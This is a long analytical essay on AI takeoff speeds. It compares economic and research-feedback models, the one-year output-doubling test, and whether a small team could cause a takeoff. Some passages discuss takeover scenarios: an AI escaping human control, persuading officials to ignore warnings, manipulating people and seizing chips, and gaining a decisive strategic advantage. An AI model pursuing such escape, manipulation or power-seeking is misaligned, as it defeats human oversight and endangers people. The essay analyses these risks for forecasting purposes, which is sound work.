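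In a simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of tasks in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. This requirement is close to Tadepalli's capability condition. Chan and colleagues accept that an explosion could overcome such bottlenecks in principle, but note that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

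### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, make the opposite simplification to Tadepalli's by treating AI labour as plentiful but limited in what it can discover. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree, and a robot can reach only the low ones. If it can reach 60 of 100 apples, a thousand robots still leave 40 on the tree.

Each new generation of AI therefore brings a burst of progress, followed by rapidly diminishing returns until people make deeper discoveries or a more capable generation arrives. Running the same agent twice doesn't give twice the benefit. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that in March 2026 one agent could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied problem.

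The results of a public competition to train a small language model quickly are consistent with this. Competitors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. One human discovery, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two improvements from AI systems saved only about 1% each, by using faster library calls and combining two operations on the chip.

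Bursts of progress can still turn into an explosion, because discoveries in AI research make AI better at finding more of them. Progress sustains itself if each discovery AI makes brings more than one new discovery within its reach. Whether that happens depends on how many fairly simple improvements lie just beyond what AI can find now. Nobody has counted them, and we can't infer their number from a single estimate of r, which doesn't distinguish shallow discoveries from deep ones.

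### What an even chance of explosion means for takeoff

Tadepalli's definition of a software explosion requires only that growth eventually keep accelerating. With the lower of the two returns, 1.07, that acceleration would be very slow at first, so a 49% chance of a software explosion would not mean the same chance of a fast takeoff.

The 17-month speed-up in Chan and colleagues' example requires an r of 1.39. A rough calculation from Tadepalli's input ranges suggests that both returns are at least that high in about a fifth of draws. So an explosion lasting a year or two is much less likely than an explosion of any kind, even before accounting for a shortage of experiments.

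Other routes to a fast takeoff raise the chance again. Hardware research could become part of the feedback loop, or research could rise several hundredfold before the remaining human tasks stopped the increase. Davidson also expects full automation to make AI progress two or three times as fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating. For a fast takeoff under the doubling criterion, companies would also have to turn better AI into goods and services quickly enough to double world output within a year, which none of these models of research can test by itself.

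## When AI's abilities and world output come apart

Better AI raises world output only after people put it to work, and it could change who holds power before then. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) therefore considers output a poor measure of takeoff. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks there is a good chance that this point will come years before growth rises, though he says it could also come years after.

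### Power before growth

To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. An AI that advises a political faction doesn't have to be, since its advice might be worth $1 million a day to that faction. New products also need factories and customers, which can take years to build up. Taking power can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI that wanted control might not have to conquer anything. Kokotajlo thinks it could be enough to persuade officials to keep ignoring the small group of people who warn about it. Growth could also stay ordinary if rival governments keep their best AI off the market.

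Kokotajlo also argues that output fails as a measure whether or not AI's important skills arrive together. If they do, he expects an abrupt takeoff that ends before output can respond. Otherwise, the skills that raise growth could come before or after the dangerous ones. The first half of this argument is weaker than the second, because skills could arrive together and still take ten years to go from poor and expensive to good and cheap, which would give output time to rise too.

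His historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the oceans, although world growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. Growth had begun to rise earlier, but it was still only about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, so the precedent shows that power can shift enormously while output grows very slowly.

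The doubling criterion could give the wrong answer in two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, companies take years to adopt each new AI system, so growth stays at 3% until it jumps to 300%. This counts as a fast takeoff, even though everyone can see AI improving and smaller accidents give plenty of warning. In the second, a government takes over the country's computing centres and suddenly produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI escapes human control but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff counts as slow.

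The second future can happen only if AI stays expensive for a long time. Cutting the cost from $10,000 an hour to $10 takes about ten halvings. That would take less than four years if running costs halved every 4.5 months, the pace of software efficiency gains in Chan and colleagues' example.

### Smooth progress that looks sudden

World output can also jump when AI is adopted without delay. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that a small, quickly growing AI sector hardly affects total output until it is nearly as large as the rest of the economy. In his reply, Christiano considers the simplest case, in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and total output is the sum of AI and human output. As in the similar economy described earlier, takeoff is then fast if AI output grows quickly enough, even if it grows smoothly. If human output is constant, AI output has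 to grow by a factor of more than about 2.97 a year for takeoff to be fast.

Christiano believed that AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, which would make takeoff fast in this model. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but he put nearly all of that probability on futures close to the boundary between fast and slow. He gave less than 10% to the most abrupt futures.

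People and AI are usually more productive together than apart, and this slows takeoff down. If people alone would produce 1 and AI alone would produce A, a simple way to represent it is

total output = (1 + √A)²

If people and AI would each produce 1 unit alone, they now produce 4 together instead of 2. AI therefore raises total output noticeably while the amount it could produce alone is still small.

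| Yearly factor for AI output (m) | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling, perfect substitutes | The same, if people and AI complement each other |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.85-fold | 6.2-fold |
| 3 | 1.98-fold | 4.0-fold |
| 4 | 1.50-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 10 | 1.12-fold | 1.5-fold |

The boundary rises from about 3 to about 5.6. AI that multiplies its output tenfold each year still fails the test, even though its progress is perfectly smooth. Christiano put the chance at perhaps 30% that one kind of complementarity, in which AI does short tasks and people do long ones, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. A commenter replied that complementarity was low enough to ignore in practice.

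With stronger complementarity, output may never double within a year. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks as soon as it matches people at them, people keep doing the other half, and the substitution parameter ρ is −0.5, as in Davidson's model. Output can then rise at most fourfold, however much AI labour there is. If AI labour triples every year, output grows by 61% in the first year and 3.2-fold over four years, but never doubles within a single year. If AI labour grows tenfold a year, output more than doubles in the first year, so the takeoff counts as fast.

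The slower of these two paths shows another weakness of the test. Suppose after four years AI learns to do the remaining half of the tasks. Its labour is then spread over twice as many tasks, but output still jumps more than twelvefold. The takeoff still counts as slow under the test, because output had already doubled within four years before the jump.

### Factories, machines and the cost of haste

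These examples leave out physical capital, such as buildings and machines. In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if capital and technology stay fixed. Better planning can't replace physical inputs, such as the bricks in a house, so going from 100 billion AGIs to 1 trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two.

A fourfold limit on output still allows two doublings. If output reached the limit in two years, it could double in each of them, and takeoff would be fast. If it took eight years at a steady pace, output would double every four years and never in a single year. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), many sceptics argue that some scarce input will hold growth back, but don't convincingly show how much growth it would allow first.

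Capital also takes time and money to expand. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how automation affects the world economy, includes an extra cost for building quickly:

total spending = I + a · I² / (2K)

Here I is the new capital installed in a year, K is the existing stock, and a is the adjustment time, one year by default. If total spending in a year equals the whole existing stock, about 73% of it becomes new capital and 27% is lost to haste. (The paper's description of this parameter says that around 70% is lost, which doesn't follow from the equation.)

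The size of the capital stock is a bigger obstacle than the waste. *GATE* starts with about $450 trillion of capital and $105 trillion of yearly output. With depreciation and adjustment costs included, doubling the capital stock in one year would initially require spending about $470 trillion a year, or 4.5 times world output. Doubling it in four years would take about $120 trillion a year, which is also more than world output.

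An early one-year doubling of output would therefore have to come mostly from using existing capital better. *GATE* allows this because labour can partly substitute for capital. With capital fixed, output doubles when effective labour rises 2.9-fold.

*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* argues that capital limits growth less than it seems to. Much of the value of a complex machine comes from the skilled labour that went into it and its parts, so cheap AI labour would make machines cheaper. Growth might also consist of better hospitals and medical equipment, where design is harder than physical production. This is a good reason not to treat the capital stock as fixed for long, but people or robots still have to build the new equipment.

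*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast production could grow if machines did all the work, using US data on what each industry buys from the others. With present production methods, the economy could double in about a year, even after allowing for construction delays and the depletion of resources. If people saved a moderate share of the output and consumed the rest, doubling would take about two years. So even a fully automated economy might never double in one year unless its production methods improved.

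### What GATE predicts

Epoch AI reports that automation in *GATE* raises growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, or 6% to 60% a year, over roughly a decade. At 60%, output doubles in about a year and a half, so there could be several four-year doublings but no one-year doubling.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, find that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though exceeding 30% a year takes 50–70% automation. Growth at 40% automation is 12% a year, which doubles output in about six years, once they also assume that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, developers don't receive all the benefits of their research, and workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

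The model's dates deserve little trust. Its default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same settings give an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, far more than anyone was spending. *GATE* leaves out the time businesses need to adopt AI and the robots needed for physical work, both of which would slow growth. But it also leaves out AI's contribution to research outside AI, and it can't produce a software intelligence explosion as usually described. *GATE* is better evidence that partial automation could greatly raise growth than that it will do so soon.

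### What counts as output

Measured output also depends on how statisticians combine goods whose prices change by very different amounts. Suppose dollar incomes stay the same, people spend half their income on goods that AI can make and half on things it can't, and only the AI-made goods become cheaper.

| Fall in the price of AI-made goods | Growth in output, valued with the original basket of goods | Growth in output, if people keep spending half their income on AI-made goods and the index keeps adjusting |
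|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 100-fold |

In the middle column, the second price fall is a thousand times as large as the first but adds almost nothing to output, because the other half of the basket costs as much as before. People usually spend a smaller share on things that become very cheap, so the actual figure would probably fall between the two columns. A fast enough price fall could produce a one-year doubling under one method but not the other.

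AI research is particularly hard to value. Christiano thought AI might do most of its early work inside AI companies, where doing the work of millions of people, rather than billions, could be enough to speed up progress. Ten million workers are only about 0.3% of the world's workforce, so their direct contribution to output would be small. He thought the same events could count as a fast or slow takeoff depending on how much this research was worth. If accountants valued it by its long-run benefits, output would start to rise earlier, so he thought a fast takeoff would be fairly unlikely.

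### Rules, habits and slower countries

Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep output close to its usual trend until an AI can ignore the rules. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such obstacles as permanent, and want to know whether simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work differently.

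This view fits a gradual rise in output better than a sudden one, because hospitals, courts and factories would change at different times. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if a very capable AI could reorganise a business by itself, or start a new one without the old habits.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) gives rough estimates of these delays. The central scenario allows a few years for AI research and software businesses, and about another decade for power stations, factories, regulation and reorganisation. Growth in the leading economies rises to 18% a year after 15 years, and poorer countries follow ten years later. Latham-Proença holds the 15 years "loosely" and takes the 18% from another model's scenario. At 18% a year, output takes about four years to double, so the scenario never comes near a one-year doubling. If AI can automate only half of the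 work that people now do, growth levels off at 7.7%, which is too slow for even a four-year doubling.

RAND finds a smaller effect. In its simulations, annual growth averages 3.8 percentage points higher when AI can replace people completely than when it only assists them. Added to today's 3%, that would double output about every ten years.

Differences between countries can also make a fast takeoff look slow. Suppose economies that produce half of world output suddenly jump from 3% growth to doubling every year, while the other half continues at 3%. World output grows by about 52% in the first year and 67% in the second. It doubles in less than two years, but it can't double within one year until the slower half speeds up as well, so the takeoff counts as slow under the test.

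### Late 2026

The International Monetary Fund forecasts that world growth will remain near 3% in 2026. US output per person grew by about 1.9% a year between 2016 and 2024, barely above its average since the 1820s, according to World Bank figures quoted by Latham-Proença. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they have released. An unreleased model can speed up its owner's research, but it does little for output elsewhere.

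One would expect ordinary growth alongside rapidly improving AI before a fast takeoff, but also if output never doubled within a year. Which outcome follows depends on what is holding output back. A company can release a model in a day, and a government can lift a ban almost as quickly, so AI that has improved behind such a barrier could affect the economy abruptly. Factories, power supplies and trained staff take much longer to build up, so a shortage of them would slow the one-year doubling as well as the growth before it.

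Most of the limits on output are of this second kind, physical or organisational. The gap between AI's abilities and output therefore seems to make no one-year doubling more likely than a failed test, at least for the next several years. If robots later made factories much quicker to build, growth could rise enough for a one-year doubling. Growth would probably rise in stages, which would make a slow takeoff more likely. A fast takeoff would require AI to get around several limits at once.

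### Other ways to measure takeoff

Davidson defends output as a measure of takeoff because it tends to rise and fall with military power, technological progress and the total productive capacity of civilisation. A state with twice the factories, for example, can usually build twice the weapons. But he agrees with Kokotajlo that output is a lagging indicator and that dangerous abilities could appear long before it rises. His defence works better for power that depends on production than for persuasion or hacking, which need few factories.

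One alternative measure is the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. By Davidson's count, world growth last exceeded 5% in 2006, and its five-year average last did so in 1974. He would exclude recoveries from wars and disasters. Unlike the doubling criterion, this measure can describe an economy that levels off at 30% growth and never doubles in a year. But the result depends on where the range ends. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, growth in the leading economies passes 5% after about five and a half years and 15% after about 12, but it levels off at 18%, so it would never reach the 20% that marks the end of the takeoff.

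Davidson's main measure, the time from when AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can perform 100%, counts AI that nobody has deployed. He also considered an endpoint that doesn't depend on deployment, the first year in which the world's computers could run 10 billion AGIs, nearly three times the number of human workers. Both are hard to observe. Davidson also suggested separate measures for military power and technology, each starting when AI makes a significant difference in that field, but he did not work out how to quantify them.

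Kokotajlo would judge takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn
- whether the most important AI systems differ from one another
- how widely people worry about the risks
- whether several projects are close to the lead
- how much else in the world is changing

The more of these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff. He concedes that there are no precise rules for deciding whether they hold, and two observers could easily disagree about how worried people are. But each condition bears directly on whether people could still respond, and some are fairly easy to track, such as how far the leading developer is ahead of its nearest rival.

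A reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested share prices as another signal, since investors might bid up AI companies before their products raised output. But share prices reflect expected profits, so they could stay low before a dangerous takeoff if investors didn't foresee it or expected governments to take the profits.

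## Why the models make takeoff in weeks, or by a small team, unlikely

All of these measures need time to work. If takeoff lasted three weeks, nobody could track the growth rate, the number of leading projects or the level of public worry while it happened. In the models of AI research, such a short takeoff is unlikely, and it is hard to see how a small team could bring one about.

The results about takeoff length and group size are separate. The length depends on how far AI has to improve and how quickly it improves, while the size of the group depends mostly on who has the computing power. For example, a giant company could in principle go from modest AI to superintelligence in a month, and a small team could start a takeoff that lasts ten years.

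### How fast AI would have to improve

In Davidson's framework, takeoff lasts as long as developers need to cross the effective compute gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year,

years to cross the gap = log(gap) / log(yearly growth factor)

Davidson's best guess for the gap is 10,000-fold. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects effective compute to grow more than 5-fold a year during takeoff, and possibly 100-fold. Both rates already include AI's help with the research.

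| Gap | Time at 5-fold growth a year | Time at 100-fold growth a year | Yearly growth needed to cross it in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 5.7 years | 2 years | 10^48-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 1 year | 10^24-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 6 months | 1 trillion-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 3 months | 1 month | 130-fold |

Even at 100-fold growth a year, effective compute rises by less than 50% in a month. A takeoff in weeks therefore requires either a tiny gap or a break in the trend.

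A tenfold gap is plausible. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and an AI model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, needs roughly ten times as much computation. If chimpanzees optimised by evolution for cognitive tasks still couldn't do 20% of them, a tenfold increase in computation might cover the whole gap. The gap could be even smaller, because people spend only one to two times as long learning as chimpanzees do, not three times.

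But a tenfold gap still takes six months to cross at the highest rate Davidson considered. For a takeoff of one month, the gap would have to be about 1.5-fold, so an increase that small would have to take AI from doing a fifth of all cognitive work to doing all of it. That is much smaller than past increases, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, whose training run was about 300 times as large.

Developers can break the trend once by moving more of their chips to a single training run. If a company uses 5% of its chips for its largest training run, it can give the next run half of them and get ten times the computing power without waiting for better hardware or software. Even so, takeoff takes longer than a few weeks in Davidson's fast scenarios. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, a medium training requirement with aggressive values for the other inputs gives a takeoff of 0.4 years, or about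 five months, while conservative values give 27 years. Davidson puts a 10% chance on a takeoff in under three months, mostly because of jumps that the model leaves out.

### Rounds of improvement

In practice, AI improves in rounds. Developers train a system, the system helps with research, and the results go into its successor. Most growth equations instead treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI immediately sped up work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether AI's ability can become infinite in a finite time, as it does in hyperbolic growth.

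Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. According to Ord's theorem, ability reaches a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time
- the gains in ability from all the rounds add up to infinity

If the first condition fails, only a finite number of rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the second fails, ability never passes some fixed level, however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date and together raise ability past every level.

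For example, suppose ability A starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A² per three-month round. If the improvement is continuous, A grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity after three months. The next table shows what happens if the gain of A² arrives only at the end of each round.

| Months elapsed | Ability | Average doubling time during the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 3 | 2 | 3 months |
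| 6 | 6 | 1.9 months |
| 9 | 42 | 1.1 months |
| 12 | 1,806 | 17 days |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 8 days |

After three months, when the continuous curve is already infinite, ability in this version has only doubled. This version never reaches a singularity, because every round takes three months, even though its doubling time shrinks towards zero as it would before a singularity. Doubling time depends on both the length of a round and the size of its gain, so a loop that doubles ability in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds. Whether infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time depends only on their length.

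The rounds have to get shorter quickly enough, as this table shows for a first round of three months.

| Length of round number n | Time for 10 rounds | Time for 1,000 rounds | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 3 months | 2.5 years | 250 years | infinite |
| 3/n months | 9 months | 22 months | infinite |
| 3/n^1.01 months | 9 months | 22 months | 25 years |
| 10% shorter each time | 20 months | 30 months | 30 months |
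| half as long each time | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The second and third rows are almost identical for the first thousand rounds, but only the third reaches a singularity, and that takes 25 years. A path with a singularity can even be the slower one for most of its length. Ord compares a loop of the second kind, in which ability multiplies enormously in each round, with a loop of the third kind, in which round n adds only 1/n to ability. The loop of the third kind has the singularity, though its ability rises by only about 7.5 in the first thousand rounds.

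### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a minimum, and each generation still improves ability by a fixed percentage, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a very fast exponential. Later it slows as ability approaches a limit, such as the best that a given kind of algorithm can do.

This exponential could be fast enough for a very short takeoff. If each round improves effective compute by 30%, three-month rounds multiply it by about 2.9 a year. One-week rounds multiply it by about 840,000 a year and cross a tenfold gap in nine weeks. Ord's theorem rules out infinite ability here, but transforming the world doesn't require it. Ord also warns that AI research would be dangerously fast if it ran at a constant ten times its present speed, making a decade of progress every year.

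The theorem also doesn't limit the gain from a single round. The length of a round and the growth it produces are separate quantities, as in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor example. So the case against a takeoff in weeks depends on how short real rounds can become and how much each can add.

### Training runs of three months

Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important slow step in AI research, since a run can take three months or more. If every improvement needed a new run, a three-week takeoff would end before the first AI-designed successor had finished training, so one run would have to cross the whole gap. Even a one-year takeoff would have time for only four runs, and each would have to multiply effective compute by ten to cross a 10,000-fold gap.

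Starting a new run every week would let the company release systems more often, but a system still couldn't do research until its own training had finished. Each cycle would therefore take at least three months, however many runs were under way at once.

Developers can get around this limit by continuing to improve a model they have already trained, for example by giving it further practice on problems with checkable answers or by rewriting the software that connects it to its tools. Ord notes that each round of rewriting can take seconds. But this software is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects the improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. At the other extreme, developing a new chipmaking technology can take decades.

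The second way is to make training more efficient, so that a run reaches the same level sooner. Suppose researchers double training efficiency between one run and the next, with a fixed number of chips. If every run lasts three months, effective compute doubles each time and passes ten times its starting level after four runs, or one year. Developers could instead use part of each gain to shorten the run, making each one 29% shorter than the last while still raising effective compute by 41%. They would then need seven runs, but these would take only six and a half months in total.

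That is a large saving, but the takeoff still takes months. It also depends on researchers doubling efficiency between steadily shorter runs, the last of which takes about eight days. Chan and colleagues find it unclear how far either method can go, and they have no direct evidence of how much slow processes would delay progress. AI can test its ideas and learn from the results within minutes in programming and mathematics, but it may have to wait for experiments in fields such as biology. Training time is therefore a good reason to doubt a takeoff of three weeks, but a much weaker reason to doubt one of six months.

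### What a small team would lack

No simulation includes a small team competing against a large company. Davidson's model adds up all the world's chips, assigns a share of them to the largest training run and treats research as a single worldwide effort. Most models of the software feedback loop likewise have one stock of chips and one AI workforce. These models suggest that takeoff by a small team is unlikely only indirectly, by making progress depend on resources that large companies have.

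Computing power is the clearest example. A small team with a thousandth of the leading company's chips would need software a thousand times as efficient to train an equally good system in the same time. That is ten doublings of efficiency. In Chan and colleagues' example, the field's efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, so the team would have to be almost four years ahead of everyone else.

AI researchers also run on chips, so a team with fewer chips could run fewer of them. If a large developer could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, a team with a thousandth of the chips could run 20,000, which is more than the thousands of human researchers at the leading companies. The larger workforce would also waste more of its effort on duplicated work. But even if doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, the large developer would still progress about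 32 times as fast as the small team.

The calculation also assumes that the team has an AI as good as its rival's. Companies use their most advanced systems internally first, so outsiders work with older ones. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models lag the best closed ones by four months. Large developers can also record the work of their own staff, which gives them unmatched data on how AI research is done, while a team of ten people has little such data of its own to train on.

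A small team could still have the best idea, but in these models an idea is just one more gain in efficiency. That single gain would have to make up for the team's shortages of chips, data and AI labour.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

As progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability. The next table shows how far ahead in ability a four-month lead would put a developer.

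| Yearly growth in effective compute | Advantage in effective compute from a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 10 million-fold (5-fold growth sped up ten times) | about 210-fold |

For this reason, Ord expects faster progress to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Davidson adds that a short takeoff leaves less time for advances to spread, so fewer groups would have the most powerful AI. One of these groups might gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to take over the world. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might attack first.

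The advantage in the table may not last. A rival four months behind goes through the same acceleration four months later, and it catches up if the leader reaches the limits of its software or hardware. The rival can also steal or copy the leader's methods. A lead matters most if the leader can use it to do something irreversible before rivals catch up.

Whoever is ahead when progress speeds up gets this benefit, and in the models that is probably a developer with a lot of computing power. **The models therefore allow a takeoff inside one large company, which is a different case from a takeoff by a small team.** Chan and colleagues' feedback loop runs on a single developer's chips. Davidson's fastest takeoffs require one training run to use a large share of the world's chips, which is easier to arrange if one company or government controls most of them.

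Such a takeoff might involve very few people. Once AI does the research, a company needs its chips more than its staff, and a handful of executives could direct millions of AI researchers. But they would need one of the largest collections of chips in the world, housed in data centres whose locations governments would know.

### A brain in a box in a basement

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes a takeoff to which none of these limits would apply. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise to superintelligence.) He expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered learning algorithm that works more like the human brain. He doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent.

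Byrnes's evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human brain. The cortex, which he considers the main source of human intelligence, consists of about 100 million similar units that run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building the cortex fit in the fairly small human genome. With this one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, which their ancestors on the savannah didn't need. People can learn new jobs without having their brains redesigned. Byrnes expects the same of the new algorithm, so no one would have to spend years adapting it to each industry.

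His estimates are very different from those behind the models.

| | Byrnes | Estimates for the present kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to train human-level AI | a thousandth of GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10^22 operations | 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, in Davidson's best guess |
| Research needed to get from an unimpressive system to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | millions of person-years, in Byrnes's reading of *AI 2027* |
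| Length of a training run | a couple of weeks | three months or more |
| Groups able to build it | tens of thousands | a few large companies |

He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train such a system, though he expects researchers to use at least ten data-centre chips. Going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence would take two years at most, and could take almost no time if a single training run passed both levels in the same week.

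The last step is so short because most of the work would be done before many people took notice. Language models became useful early by imitating human writing, but the new algorithm would have to learn almost everything for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go by playing against itself. It would earn little money or attention until it could do something language models can't. By then, Byrnes thinks, it would have nearly everything it needed, and developers could make it superhuman with more training, higher speed and more copies.

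On this view, takeoff doesn't need self-improvement. In Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty, progress speeds up because the difficulty suddenly falls, not because AI adds to the effort. Ord's theorem sets no limit, since one round could be enough. A shortage of chips would stop almost nobody. Byrnes also expects superintelligence to arrive before companies have put the new kind of AI to much use, and he explicitly rejects Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff.

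### Whether the first version would be cheap

Byrnes can't think of a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it from reaching superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further work, and he challenges people who expect a slower takeoff to name one.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that the first working version might need a thousand times as much computation as the brain, and that researchers might take years to make it efficient. Meanwhile, a company with a huge data centre could run the inefficient version. The commenter expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and thinks the early version could automate much of AI research. The takeoff would then begin inside a large company and look more like the takeoffs in the growth models.

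The commenter also doubts that a simple algorithm must be quick to perfect. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field took many years to get from that core to present systems. Byrnes answered part of this objection in July 2026. He argued that language models' long run of efficiency gains, to the extent that it is real, comes from their dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like algorithm would not share. Nobody has built such an algorithm, so neither side can test its claim.

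How quickly an AI could go from skilled to strongly superhuman depends heavily on how much computation the first version uses. The commenter estimates from AlphaZero's record that going from the level of a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one takes about 30 to 300 times as much computation. A 300-fold increase takes three and a half years at 5-fold growth a year if the skilled version already fills a data centre, but if it runs on one graphics card, its owners can rent 300 cards the same day.

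Evolution gives some reason to expect several steps. It could build the brain only through small changes, most of which had to be useful when they appeared. The brain's algorithm may therefore combine many separate discoveries, each of which would make an AI somewhat better. But researchers don't have to make these discoveries in the same order as evolution, so their AI may be useless until they make the last one, like a steam engine that is missing a part.

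A superintelligence that could run on one graphics card also wouldn't guarantee that a small team stayed ahead. A company with a million chips could run about a million copies as soon as it learned how. The small team would have to keep its method secret, or its AI would have to act before anyone caught up. Byrnes thinks that most of the relevant research consists of toy models whose inventors publish them openly, which makes the missing piece easier for a small group to find but harder to keep secret. He believes a short lead could still be decisive, because the first superintelligence would find many poorly protected chips, ways to make money and people to manipulate.

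### Continuity as an assumption

The models leave out the kind of jump Byrnes describes, so they don't show that he is wrong. In Jones's equation, software improves smoothly by construction. Davidson's model uses a smooth curve to relate the size of a training run to the share of tasks AI can do, and a single input, the gap, sets how steep the curve is. The user can make the curve steeper but can't add a jump that comes without warning.

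*Modelling Continuous Progress* uses a simpler model, in which one parameter, d, sets how suddenly AI becomes able to improve itself. If d is zero, AI never gains this ability, and if d is infinite, AI gains it all at once on reaching a certain level of intelligence. Values in between make the ability rise smoothly, and more steeply the larger d is. The value of d has to be chosen before the model is run, so the results are not evidence about which value is right.

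*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* likewise treats a jump in ability and an intelligence explosion as separate questions. It classifies Yudkowsky as expecting both, Christiano as expecting an explosion without a jump, and Hanson as expecting neither. It also separates out the question of whether advanced abilities will be spread among many systems or concentrated in a few. So two people could agree on every growth equation and still disagree about whether a takeoff in weeks is likely.

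A rough calculation shows how much the probability of a takeoff in under three months depends on the chance of a jump in progress. Suppose this probability is 1% if progress is continuous, since only about 1% of the runs of Davidson's model produced a takeoff of 0.3 years or less. Suppose it is 50% if someone discovers a much better kind of algorithm.

| Chance that such a discovery causes the takeoff | Overall chance of a takeoff in under three months |
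|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 60% | 30% |

Almost all of the final probability comes from the first column, which the growth models don't estimate. Doubling the 1% would raise each result by less than one percentage point. If AI keeps improving smoothly, the models imply that takeoff in weeks is very unlikely for almost any reasonable inputs. The low overall probability also depends on a judgement that a jump is unlikely.

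Some evidence supports that judgement. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely produce sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat from 2025. Most of these fields had attracted far less research money than AI.

A new kind of AI might also have a lot in common with the present kind. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares the history of AI to an evolutionary tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017. The later the branch that leads to AGI splits off from language models, the more the two will share. Since the brain is a neural network, AGI will very likely use one, and probably deep learning too. If the split comes after deep learning, the new systems could probably use much of the same hardware and many of the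 same training methods, and the companies that already have these would be the first to benefit.

Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like search engines. If they instead become good researchers, they could find the better learning algorithm themselves, and the companies with the most AI researchers would have the best chance of finding it first. Byrnes replies that it hardly matters who finds the algorithm, because it would be just as cheap and bring change just as abruptly. This is a strong argument that takeoff could still happen in weeks, but a much weaker one that a small team could cause it.
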